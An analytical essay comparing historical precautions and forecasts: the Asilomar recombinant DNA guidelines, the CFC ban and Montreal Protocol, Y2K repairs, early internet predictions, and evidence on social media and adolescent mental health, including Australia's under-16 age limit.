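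In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signers.

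Time's *Doomsday* compares this appeal to the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep atomic research secret. The National Library of Medicine says that everyone complied this time. That is probably true of open research, but nobody could check secret laboratories.

The conference the signers had called for met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most participants agreed that research should resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

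| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism, but probably not a more harmful one | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Might well create something that could cause disease or upset the environment | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows in rather than out, weakened bacteria |
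| High | Could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were especially useful because they would die outside the laboratory even if somebody was careless. The conference also advised against some experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

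The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research in the field, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in July 1976. NIH graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to use strains so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to test the strain by feeding it to animals. NIH could stop funding anyone who broke the rules.

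NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria caused far less infection than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory care.

The warning therefore seems to have been a false alarm for most of these experiments. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to be careful, but it does little to show that their care prevented a disaster. The pause also held back research only slightly, delaying certain experiments by about seven months.

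### What Asilomar left out

Critics mainly object that the organisers framed the question too narrowly, as how to do the experiments safely in a laboratory. The organisers mostly invited people who could help answer that question. In the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues say they chose people nominated by the session chairmen, scientists who were doing or considering such research, and experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 21 were journalists. Four of the five subjects on the programme were biological, and the fifth was ethical and legal concerns.

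The organisers left weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the conference but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly building a large weapons programme, whose scientists later produced dangerous bacteria that resisted antibiotics. This work was close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off.

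The conference also did little about commerce. Berg and colleagues warned that industrial use might cause serious problems in the longer term, but offered no plan for it. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. In 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though companies generally said they would follow them.

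Senator Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. The public got a say mostly through local politics. Congress passed none of the controls proposed there in the 1970s, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the controls legislators proposed in that decade became law. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel decided that the work could go ahead with a few extra precautions, which the council made law in 1977.

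Asilomar's organisers left weapons and patents off the agenda. Their best defence is that a broader agenda would probably have prevented any agreement in four days, and that biologists had no authority over either subject anyway. This seems fair, but the participants solved the easiest part of the problem, which limits Asilomar's value as a model.

### The ozone layer

A thin layer of ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Around 1930, Thomas Midgley, who had also discovered leaded petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone. They seemed to have no connection with the ozone layer. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* gives annual sales of these cans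 as 2.3 billion by 1968.

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, explained what would happen to all this gas:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not dissolve in rain, so they stay in the air for 40 to 150 years.
2. They slowly drift up to a height of 20 to 40 kilometres, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms.
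3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, forms another molecule of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine atom attacks more ozone until another reaction locks it into a stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride. Some of this chlorine later breaks free again, and the rest eventually sinks and washes out in rain.

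The chlorine comes out of steps 3 and 4 unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1974 the air held only about five years' worth of CFC production. Molina and Rowland calculated that if production stayed constant, the concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times that level. The damage would also continue for decades after production stopped, so waiting for visible damage before acting would have been too late.

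Manufacturers objected that this was only a calculation and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These bans were easy because other propellants and pump sprays were cheap. Most countries did much less, and CFC sales for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics kept growing. By the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

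### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Existing models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, mostly higher in the atmosphere. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

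The models were wrong because they left out reactions on solid surfaces. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice and acid form in the ozone layer. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into ones that sunlight easily breaks up, so when the sun returns in spring, chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974 that they had considered only reactions between gases and that scientists knew almost nothing about reactions on particles. They were right about the danger from CFCs, but nobody had forecast where the worst damage would appear or how fast.

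In March 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not commit to cutting CFCs. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They acted on good evidence, before scientists had finished collecting the measurements that would convince most doubters that chlorine caused the ozone hole.

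They also planned ahead in case their first limits were wrong. Panels of scientists and engineers would review the evidence at least every four years, and governments could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Governments did so in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries had ten more years, and a fund from richer countries helped them pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country gained little by refusing to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

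Governments acted on CFCs in spray cans because substitutes were ready but, contrary to some popular accounts, this was not true of refrigerators. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when it saw little prospect of further regulation. In 1986 it said it could have them on sale in about five years if there was a market, and it supported international limits. DuPont needed a treaty to make the investment pay, because it couldn't easily sell an expensive replacement while its competitors sold the cheap original. Some users of CFCs didn't need a new chemical. Electronics companies, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

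In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) expected large ozone losses over Antarctica each spring until the middle of the twenty-first century. The United Nations scientific assessment of 2022 gives a similar forecast. If countries keep to the treaty, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was again making one of the banned gases, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell, which suggests that monitoring still matters.

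The ozone treaty probably prevented far more harm than the other two precautions. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. The team assumed that growth rate, but the chemistry behind the estimate is not in serious doubt.

### The year 2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of the year. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, programmers expected their employers to replace the machines long before the missing digits caused problems. But many of the programs stayed in use, and programmers kept writing two-digit dates out of habit.

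To find the age of someone born in 1960, such a program subtracts 60 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it correctly calculates 99 − 60 = 39, but in 2000 it calculates 0 − 60 = −60. It might then stop, reject the record or pay the wrong pension. Programmers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year, or tell the program to read low numbers, say 00 to 29, as 2000 to 2029. The second method was quicker but only postponed the problem.

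Each repair was simple, but a large bank or government department had millions of lines of code to search. People also worried about the chips inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment, some of which kept track of the date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists the fears of the time, including power cuts, failing water supplies and the loss of everybody's bank records.

Nobody knows exactly how much the repairs cost.

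| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | none given |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150 to $225 billion | none given |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none given | $500 billion |

These figures come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), which also lists hundreds of failures. An American spy satellite system broke down for a time. The government paid $50 million in Medicare bills a day late, 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a court computer in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. In eastern Russia, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump failed. The committee could not confirm every report or be sure that the date change was the cause.

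In one of the worst failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. The error was hard to notice, and staff did not discover it for months.

### The preparedness paradox

Preventing a harm makes the danger look exaggerated afterwards, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated work in more than 170 countries, complained that national coordinators' main problem was now second-guessing by people who had not been involved.

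A quiet outcome doesn't show whether precautions were necessary, because it could mean either that they worked or that the danger never existed. Defenders of a precaution therefore need other evidence, such as a reliable model of what would have happened without it or a comparison with places that did less. Scientists have such a model for the ozone layer. For the year 2000 problem, the best evidence is the comparison between countries.

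In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) uses differences in preparation to argue that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, while Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some poorly prepared countries. Yet Italy had only minor failures, as did American small businesses, many of which had done little to prepare.

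Quiggin thinks most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they broke, except for those that had to work without interruption. He says the evidence for this was available by early 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble, and the Gartner Group had predicted that about a third of failures would occur during 1999. He reasons that if the first third of failures included no critical ones, the best estimate was that the rest would include none either. This inference is slightly too strong, because organisations were repairing their most important systems throughout 1999, and some faults could appear only when the clock reached 2000.

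Defenders of the spending have several replies to the comparison with Italy.

Having fewer computers may explain why very poor countries spent little on Y2K, but Quiggin calls that explanation absurd for Italy. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems and still got an index ranging from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a gap that differences in the number of computers cannot explain.

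**A stronger reply is that late starters paid less for the same work.** In 1996 repairs cost $1 or $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead, automatic tools cut it to a few cents. Early starters had also found out which equipment did not need checking. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and copy them, as Italy did. But in 1996 nobody knew that prices would fall, and somebody had to develop the tools.

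**Countries hid their failures.** Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international website, although the press had reported some there. But hiding failures does not explain why serious ones were so rare, because a national blackout is far harder to hide than a billing error.

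**Poorly prepared countries did more to prepare than it seemed.** Some made repairs in the last two months of 1999, set computer clocks back or put extra staff on duty to run equipment by hand. Multinational companies also fixed their own systems wherever they operated. This is probably right, but it partly supports Quiggin, because it suggests that cheaper precautions would have been enough for many systems elsewhere.

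The replies show that the outcome in Italy does not prove the danger was imaginary, but they leave open whether the richest countries spent their money well. The clearest waste was probably in checking small devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 or 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 suggested 0.001%. The Senate committee still considers the spending justified given what people knew in 1998. That is the right way to judge the decision, though it does not excuse officials who were slow to change course in 1999.

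Neither side has changed its view much since. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin agrees in *Y2K* that the repairs mattered for large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates, but still thinks the general approach wasted a lot of other people's time and money. A programmer replied that he had found faults in the software of a company that tested blood samples for millions of patients, where a failure would quickly have created a backlog of urgent tests. Both are probably right about the organisations they knew. Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works when the failure is obvious and cheap to correct, as with a cash register, but it would not have helped the women in Sheffield. Nobody can say how much of the money went on each kind of system, because neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared the costs with the benefits.

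Quiggin explains the overspending persuasively. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and a lot of blame if something did. Recommending a full check protected him either way, because a quiet New Year would look like his success.

### What the three cases have in common

The experts gave very different amounts of warning. Berg and his colleagues warned of the danger before most of the experiments had begun. Molina and Rowland published their warning more than forty years after CFCs went on sale. Programmers had discussed the date problem since the 1980s, but politicians paid it little attention until the late 1990s. Quiggin thinks it was too late by then for a cheap solution.

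| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few laboratories at first | A few large producers, but many users and governments | Millions of businesses and public bodies |
| Clarity of mechanism | Plausible routes to harm, but no evidence of any | Clear chemistry, though the hole was a surprise | Very clear for software, unclear for chips |
| Deadline | None | None, but delay made the damage last longer | Fixed and known to everyone |
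| Cost of substitutes or repairs | Low for most experiments | Low for spray cans, higher for refrigeration but falling | High in total, though the price per line fell sharply |
| Commercial interest | Small in 1975, then growing quickly | Producers opposed limits until they could profit from substitutes | Owners feared losses and lawsuits, and consultants earned fees |

Several popular explanations of why people took precautions do not fit all three cases. The biologists and the ozone negotiators benefited from having few actors involved, but the year 2000 computer repairs involved almost every large organisation in the world. Only the computer problem had a fixed deadline. The biologists agreed to precautions without a clear idea of how serious the danger was.

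All three cases share some features. Those who gave the warnings could recommend specific precautions, such as using a weaker strain of bacteria, ending CFC production or correcting how computers handled dates. Nobody had to give up genetics, refrigerators or computers to follow their advice. Those who refused could also be penalised. NIH could withhold grants, members of the Montreal Protocol could restrict trade, and a company that neglected its computers risked trouble with customers, regulators and the courts.

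Three successes cannot prove that these features make precautions work. People cite these cases because they ended well, and any three cases compared on enough points will have some similarities by chance. Testing the idea requires looking at failures too, to see whether precautions fail more often where the features are missing. The failure to stop leaded petrol in 1925 fits this pattern, because critics had a specific remedy and refiners had other ways to stop knocking, but no federal agency had the power to ban the fuel.

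Quiggin notes that governments spent heavily on the year 2000 problem with almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious it was, but have acted less vigorously on climate change despite decades of research. Climate change has a specific remedy, replacing fossil fuels, and governments could penalise countries that refuse. The most obvious difference from CFCs is cost, since coal and oil were far more important to the world economy and for a long time had no cheap replacement.

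## The internet and social media, 1990 to 2026

Pool's group studied telephone forecasts about a century after the first were made, but researchers began studying internet forecasts much sooner. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina, and 65 undergraduates collected statements made between 1990 and 1995 about the future of computer networks. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 of these statements by 1,000 people. According to Elon University (2004), the idea came from Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center, which paid for part of the work.

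### What people expected of the internet

The Elon University team listed 200 prominent internet figures, then spent eight months searching books and newspapers for their names and collecting every prediction it found. The university acknowledges that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are slightly over-represented, because both wrote whole books about the future. The team did not mark the predictions right or wrong, so the collection gives no success rate. It also can't show how common a belief was, because reporters mostly quoted people with strong views about the internet. It does show which ideas were in print by a given date, so it can be used to test claims that nobody had thought of them.

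The predictions varied widely. Literal's *Imagining the Internet*, a summary of Anderson's book on the collection, lists the death of privacy, a paperless society, world peace and human extinction after intelligent machines take over. New Statesman (2016) quotes a 1995 entry in which Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, looked forward to his daughter finding a roll-up colour screen in her cereal packet. Tolomia's *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were* picks out two other forecasts from 1995 that were much more accurate. Gates described a pocket device that would store photographs, receive messages and display maps. Negroponte described the "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble around each reader's interests.

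Other well-known predictions from those years had mixed results.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Chaum, cryptographer, 1992 | Computers can link records of what people buy, where they travel and whom they contact into one dossier | Right. Advertisers and data brokers built such dossiers |
| Howard Rheingold, writer, 1993 | People will form real friendships and communities online | Right |
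| Rheingold, in the same book | Companies and governments could use the same network to watch people | Right |
| Al Gore, US vice president, 1994 | A global network will bring "a new Athenian Age of democracy" | Wrong so far |
| Clifford Stoll, astronomer, 1995 | Online news, online shopping and remote work will come to little | Wrong about news and shopping. About 6% of American workers mainly worked from home in 2019, but 18% did in 2021 |
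| Robert Metcalfe, network engineer, 1995 | The internet will collapse in 1996 | Wrong. He later ate a copy of his column |
| Eugene Volokh, law professor, 1995 | Cheap publishing will shift power from media companies to writers and readers | Half right. Anyone can publish, but a few companies decide what most people see |

Chaum had also invented a remedy, a form of digital cash that let people pay without leaving a trail. Few shops or customers wanted it, and his company went bankrupt in 1998.

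The warning about fragmented publics came slightly later, in 1996, when the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson asked whether the internet would create a global village or "cyberbalkans". People have limited time, they reasoned, and geography forces them to spend some of it with neighbours who think differently. The internet removes that constraint, so people who prefer like-minded company could spend all their time in it. Whether this would happen, they said, depended on what people wanted. Negroponte had presented much the same ability to choose as a convenience.

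### Section 230 and the hands-off policy

Pool influenced internet policy as well as the study of forecasts. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* says that his book *Technologies of Freedom* inspired policymakers in the 1990s. He had warned that interference by regulators could delay the benefits of computer networks.

The most important American law on the subject began with a libel case. In May 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory message. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. Another court had earlier cleared a rival service, CompuServe, which did not check messages. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by removing nothing.

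Chris Cox, a Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to reverse this. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and it protects a service that removes offensive material in good faith. Cox told the House that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission" regulating the internet. He and Wyden expected companies and parents to do the job better. The section's stated aims include a competitive market and tools that give users as much control as possible over what they receive.

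President Clinton's administration extended the approach to commerce in July 1997. It said in a policy paper that the private sector should lead and that governments should keep any rules simple and few. It asked companies to protect privacy voluntarily and warned that officials might step in if they did not. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission decided, by three votes to two, that voluntary protection had fallen short, and asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress never passed a general one. Its 1998 law covered only children under 13. That law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, but most sites accepted whatever birth date a child typed.

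These officials discussed what kind of medium they wanted and wrote down their reasons, so they were not sleepwalking in Winner's sense. But they had in mind many competing services whose users would choose their own filters, and within fifteen years a few large companies were choosing the filters for users.

### Why the feed was harder to foresee than the network

Facebook opened in 2004 and introduced its News Feed in 2006. Feeds of this kind now work roughly as follows:

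1. The company gathers posts that a user could see, which may number in the thousands.
2. Software predicts from past behaviour how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first.
4. The company sells advertisements between the posts, so it earns more the longer people stay.

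The weights given to different reactions can determine which posts a user sees first. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, Facebook decided in 2018 to count a like as one point and a substantial comment as 30. For example, a holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of such a comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment would score 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, so the user would see the insult first, even if nobody at the company wanted that result.

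A forecaster in 1995 would have needed to predict smartphones, cheap machine learning, automated advertising auctions and the decision to combine them. This is the usual difficulty with a general-purpose technology. Negroponte foresaw personalised news but imagined software that worked for the reader. Elon University records that in 2004 it and Pew asked experts to respond to a statement that by 2014 the internet would enlarge people's social networks, a term that here still meant circles of acquaintances, and so "enhance trust in society".

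In 1998, two years before Google began selling search advertisements, its founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and against users.

It is still hard to say how the ranking affects politics. In 2020, academics working with Meta, then called Facebook, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment was short, though, and everyone around them still had the ranked feed.

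### The dispute over harm to adolescents

The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in 2017 that smartphones were damaging the generation that grew up with them. Jonathan Haidt of New York University made the fullest case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In a large American survey, the share of teenagers who had suffered major depression in the previous year rose from about 8% in 2010 to 20% in 2021, with the largest increase among girls. Haidt attributes the rise to phones replacing play and time with friends, and to lost sleep and constant comparison with others. He also argues that a child who is the only one to quit social media loses touch with friends, so families stay on platforms that many of them would like everyone to leave.

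Supporters often cite the US Surgeon General's warning, repeated in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*, that more than three hours of use a day can double the risk of problems such as depression. The research behind this figure observed teenagers rather than assigning them to use social media more or less, so it can't rule out that unhappy teenagers simply use it more.

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then at Oxford, analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran many of them instead of choosing one. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and wearing glasses had a stronger negative association. Twenge and Haidt replied that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the association for girls on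 social media was much larger. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in a *Nature* review of Haidt's book that hundreds of studies had mostly found no effects or small and mixed ones. Briefly's *Social media time does not increase teenagers' mental health problems* reports on a study of 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, in which heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later.

Experiments provide better evidence about cause. The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues have twice paid adults to deactivate their social media accounts. Luca Braghieri and two other economists used Facebook's college-by-college rollout in the United States to compare students who had it with students who did not yet. A Danish team led by Jesper Schmidt-Persson studied children, but restricted leisure screen use in general rather than social media specifically.

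| Study | Method | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott, 2020 | US adults left Facebook for four weeks | Well-being up 0.09 |
| Allcott, 2025 | Adults in a study of about 35,000 left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election | Emotional state up 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) |
| Braghieri, 2022 | Facebook reached colleges at different times, 2004 to 2006 | Mental health down 0.085 |
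| Schmidt-Persson, 2024 | 89 families; some cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks | Children's behaviour better by 0.53 |

An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The Danish result is much larger, but the families knew what the researchers were testing. In Allcott's 2025 study, leaving Instagram helped women under 25 more than the average user, which fits Haidt's concern about girls.

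These numbers are too small to explain the rise in teenage depression. If every teenager's mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, and mental health followed a bell curve, the share with depression would rise from 8% to about 9%, compared with the 20% that the survey found. Haidt can reply that the experiments took individuals off a platform that their friends still used, and so missed the damage to friendships across the whole group. Braghieri's study partly addresses this objection, because whole colleges received Facebook together, but the Facebook of 2005 had no ranked feed and ran on computers rather than phones. The evidence supports a small average harm, perhaps a serious one for some girls, but it doesn't show that social media caused most of the rise in depression.

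### Age limits and the Australian evaluation

Politicians acted before the researchers agreed. In 2024 Annabel West, the wife of South Australia's premier, read Haidt's book and urged her husband to act. The national government soon took up the idea of an age limit. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

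The regulator surveyed families before the law took effect and again about three months later. The main analysis covered 803 children, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The figures below for accounts, attitudes and parents come from eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), and the figure for any use comes from Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

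| Families with children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agreed that most children their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

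Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their well-being. The fall in the share who thought others were missing out is the most encouraging result for Haidt, because it suggests that the trap may be weakening a little. He would have to weigh this against the larger number of uninformed parents.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared social media use on either side of the sixteenth birthday among 408 adolescents. The law covers only those under 16, and people just below and just above that age should otherwise be much alike, so use should jump at 16 if the law worked. The study found no jump, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. But the researchers chose a sample size to detect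 a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose among those over 16.

Louise Holly, a health policy researcher at the University of Geneva, said in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that nobody should have expected habits to change radically in three months. That is fair, and both teams planned twelve-month surveys for the end of 2026. The early results mostly measure enforcement. Until platforms remove most under-16s, researchers cannot learn from Australia whether removing them improves their mental health.

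Australia has meanwhile tightened the rules. GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) reports a maximum fine of A$99 million, double the original. In November the High Court heard a challenge from Reddit and a rights group, who argue that the law restricts political speech. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* reports that the judges have yet to rule. On 25 November Parliament passed a second law, which regulates how platforms work rather than who may join. Goel's *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that companies must assess the risks in their designs every year, tell the regulator before making risky changes, and let users choose a feed of accounts they follow.

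Other governments have set or proposed age limits for social media without waiting for the Australian results. *Діти і соцмережі*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Главком, lists Indonesia, Malaysia and Türkiye as countries with limits in force and describes a European Union proposal of September 2026. In June, Britain announced plans for a limit of 16. Khaama Press reports that France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

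In the United States, lawsuits have done more than legislation, because courts have blocked many of the states' laws. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay a total of up to $18 billion to nearly every state (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction*, 2026). The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, no access between midnight and six, and an option to switch off the ranked feed (Leong, *Meta To Mute Notifications During School Hours*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when it was announced.

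### Can a society sleepwalk into a disputed harm?

Winner's version of the claim is about unnoticed changes in daily life, harmful or not, and the social media feed fits it quite well. Between 2006 and about 2016, hundreds of millions of people began spending part of each day looking at posts chosen by software, with little public debate about how it chose them.

The stronger claim, that society failed to see a mental health disaster coming, needs evidence that social media caused one. Researchers with access to large surveys have looked for more than a decade and still disagree about whether the average effect matters. It would be unreasonable to expect officials in 2010 to have known the answer. The comparison with leaded petrol only partly fits, because almost nobody outside the industry studied lead for decades, while many independent researchers have studied social media.

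Governments can still be blamed for leaving the question open for so long. Ten years ago, they could have required platforms to share data or funded large trials with teenagers. A UK government research review still recommended projects to strengthen the causal evidence over the following two to three years.

### The four questions

In 1968, the computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor described online communities of people with shared interests. By 1995, predictions of the network and the pocket device were common, but hardly anyone described a feed that software ranks by predicted engagement.

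Chaum, Rheingold, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson foresaw surveillance and a fragmented public, and explained why they might happen. The effects on teenagers' mental health attracted far less attention. Parents and politicians in the 1990s worried mainly about pornography and strangers, which is why Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act.

Federal officials accepted the privacy warning by 2000, but Congress did not act on it. In contrast, governments accepted Haidt's argument about adolescents while many researchers in the field still doubted it.

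Australia set its age limit for social media more than twenty years after Facebook opened. In its first months, the law was more effective at closing accounts than at keeping children off the platforms. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by then.

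## What studies of old forecasts and warnings found, 1976 to today

Henderson was right about leaded petrol, and the signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum were wrong about jobs, but because of the selection effect, individual cases like these can't show how often forecasts come true. Since the 1970s a few researchers have tried to find out by collecting old forecasts in bulk and scoring them, and others have done something similar with warnings.

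### Wise's count of American predictions

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, puts the number of predictions at 1,556. Fewer than half had come true or seemed to be on the way to coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

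Wise also found that experts had little advantage. General technical knowledge helped slightly, if at all, and knowledge of the particular field made no difference. But Armstrong, describing the same study, says that people with experience in the field seemed to do slightly better. Pool had found that the best forecasts of the telephone came from insiders, but those insiders were building the system themselves.

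Armstrong argued from this and other studies that expertise beyond a minimum, which people can acquire quickly, is of little use in forecasting change. He advised readers to hire the cheapest expert. But most of his evidence was about share prices, psychiatric patients and opinion polls, so it only weakly supports a rule about forecasting technology decades ahead. Expertise probably helps with some subjects and not others. In 2023 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored political forecasts that experts had made for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

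Armstrong also describes a case in which hospital administrators ignored a forecast. Experts had estimated how many beds six community hospitals in Michigan would need. Where the administrators expected a different number, they used their own figure, which was higher than the experts' at five of the six hospitals. As a result, the hospitals had a 50% oversupply of beds.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

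In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony J. Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined how accurate the list had been.

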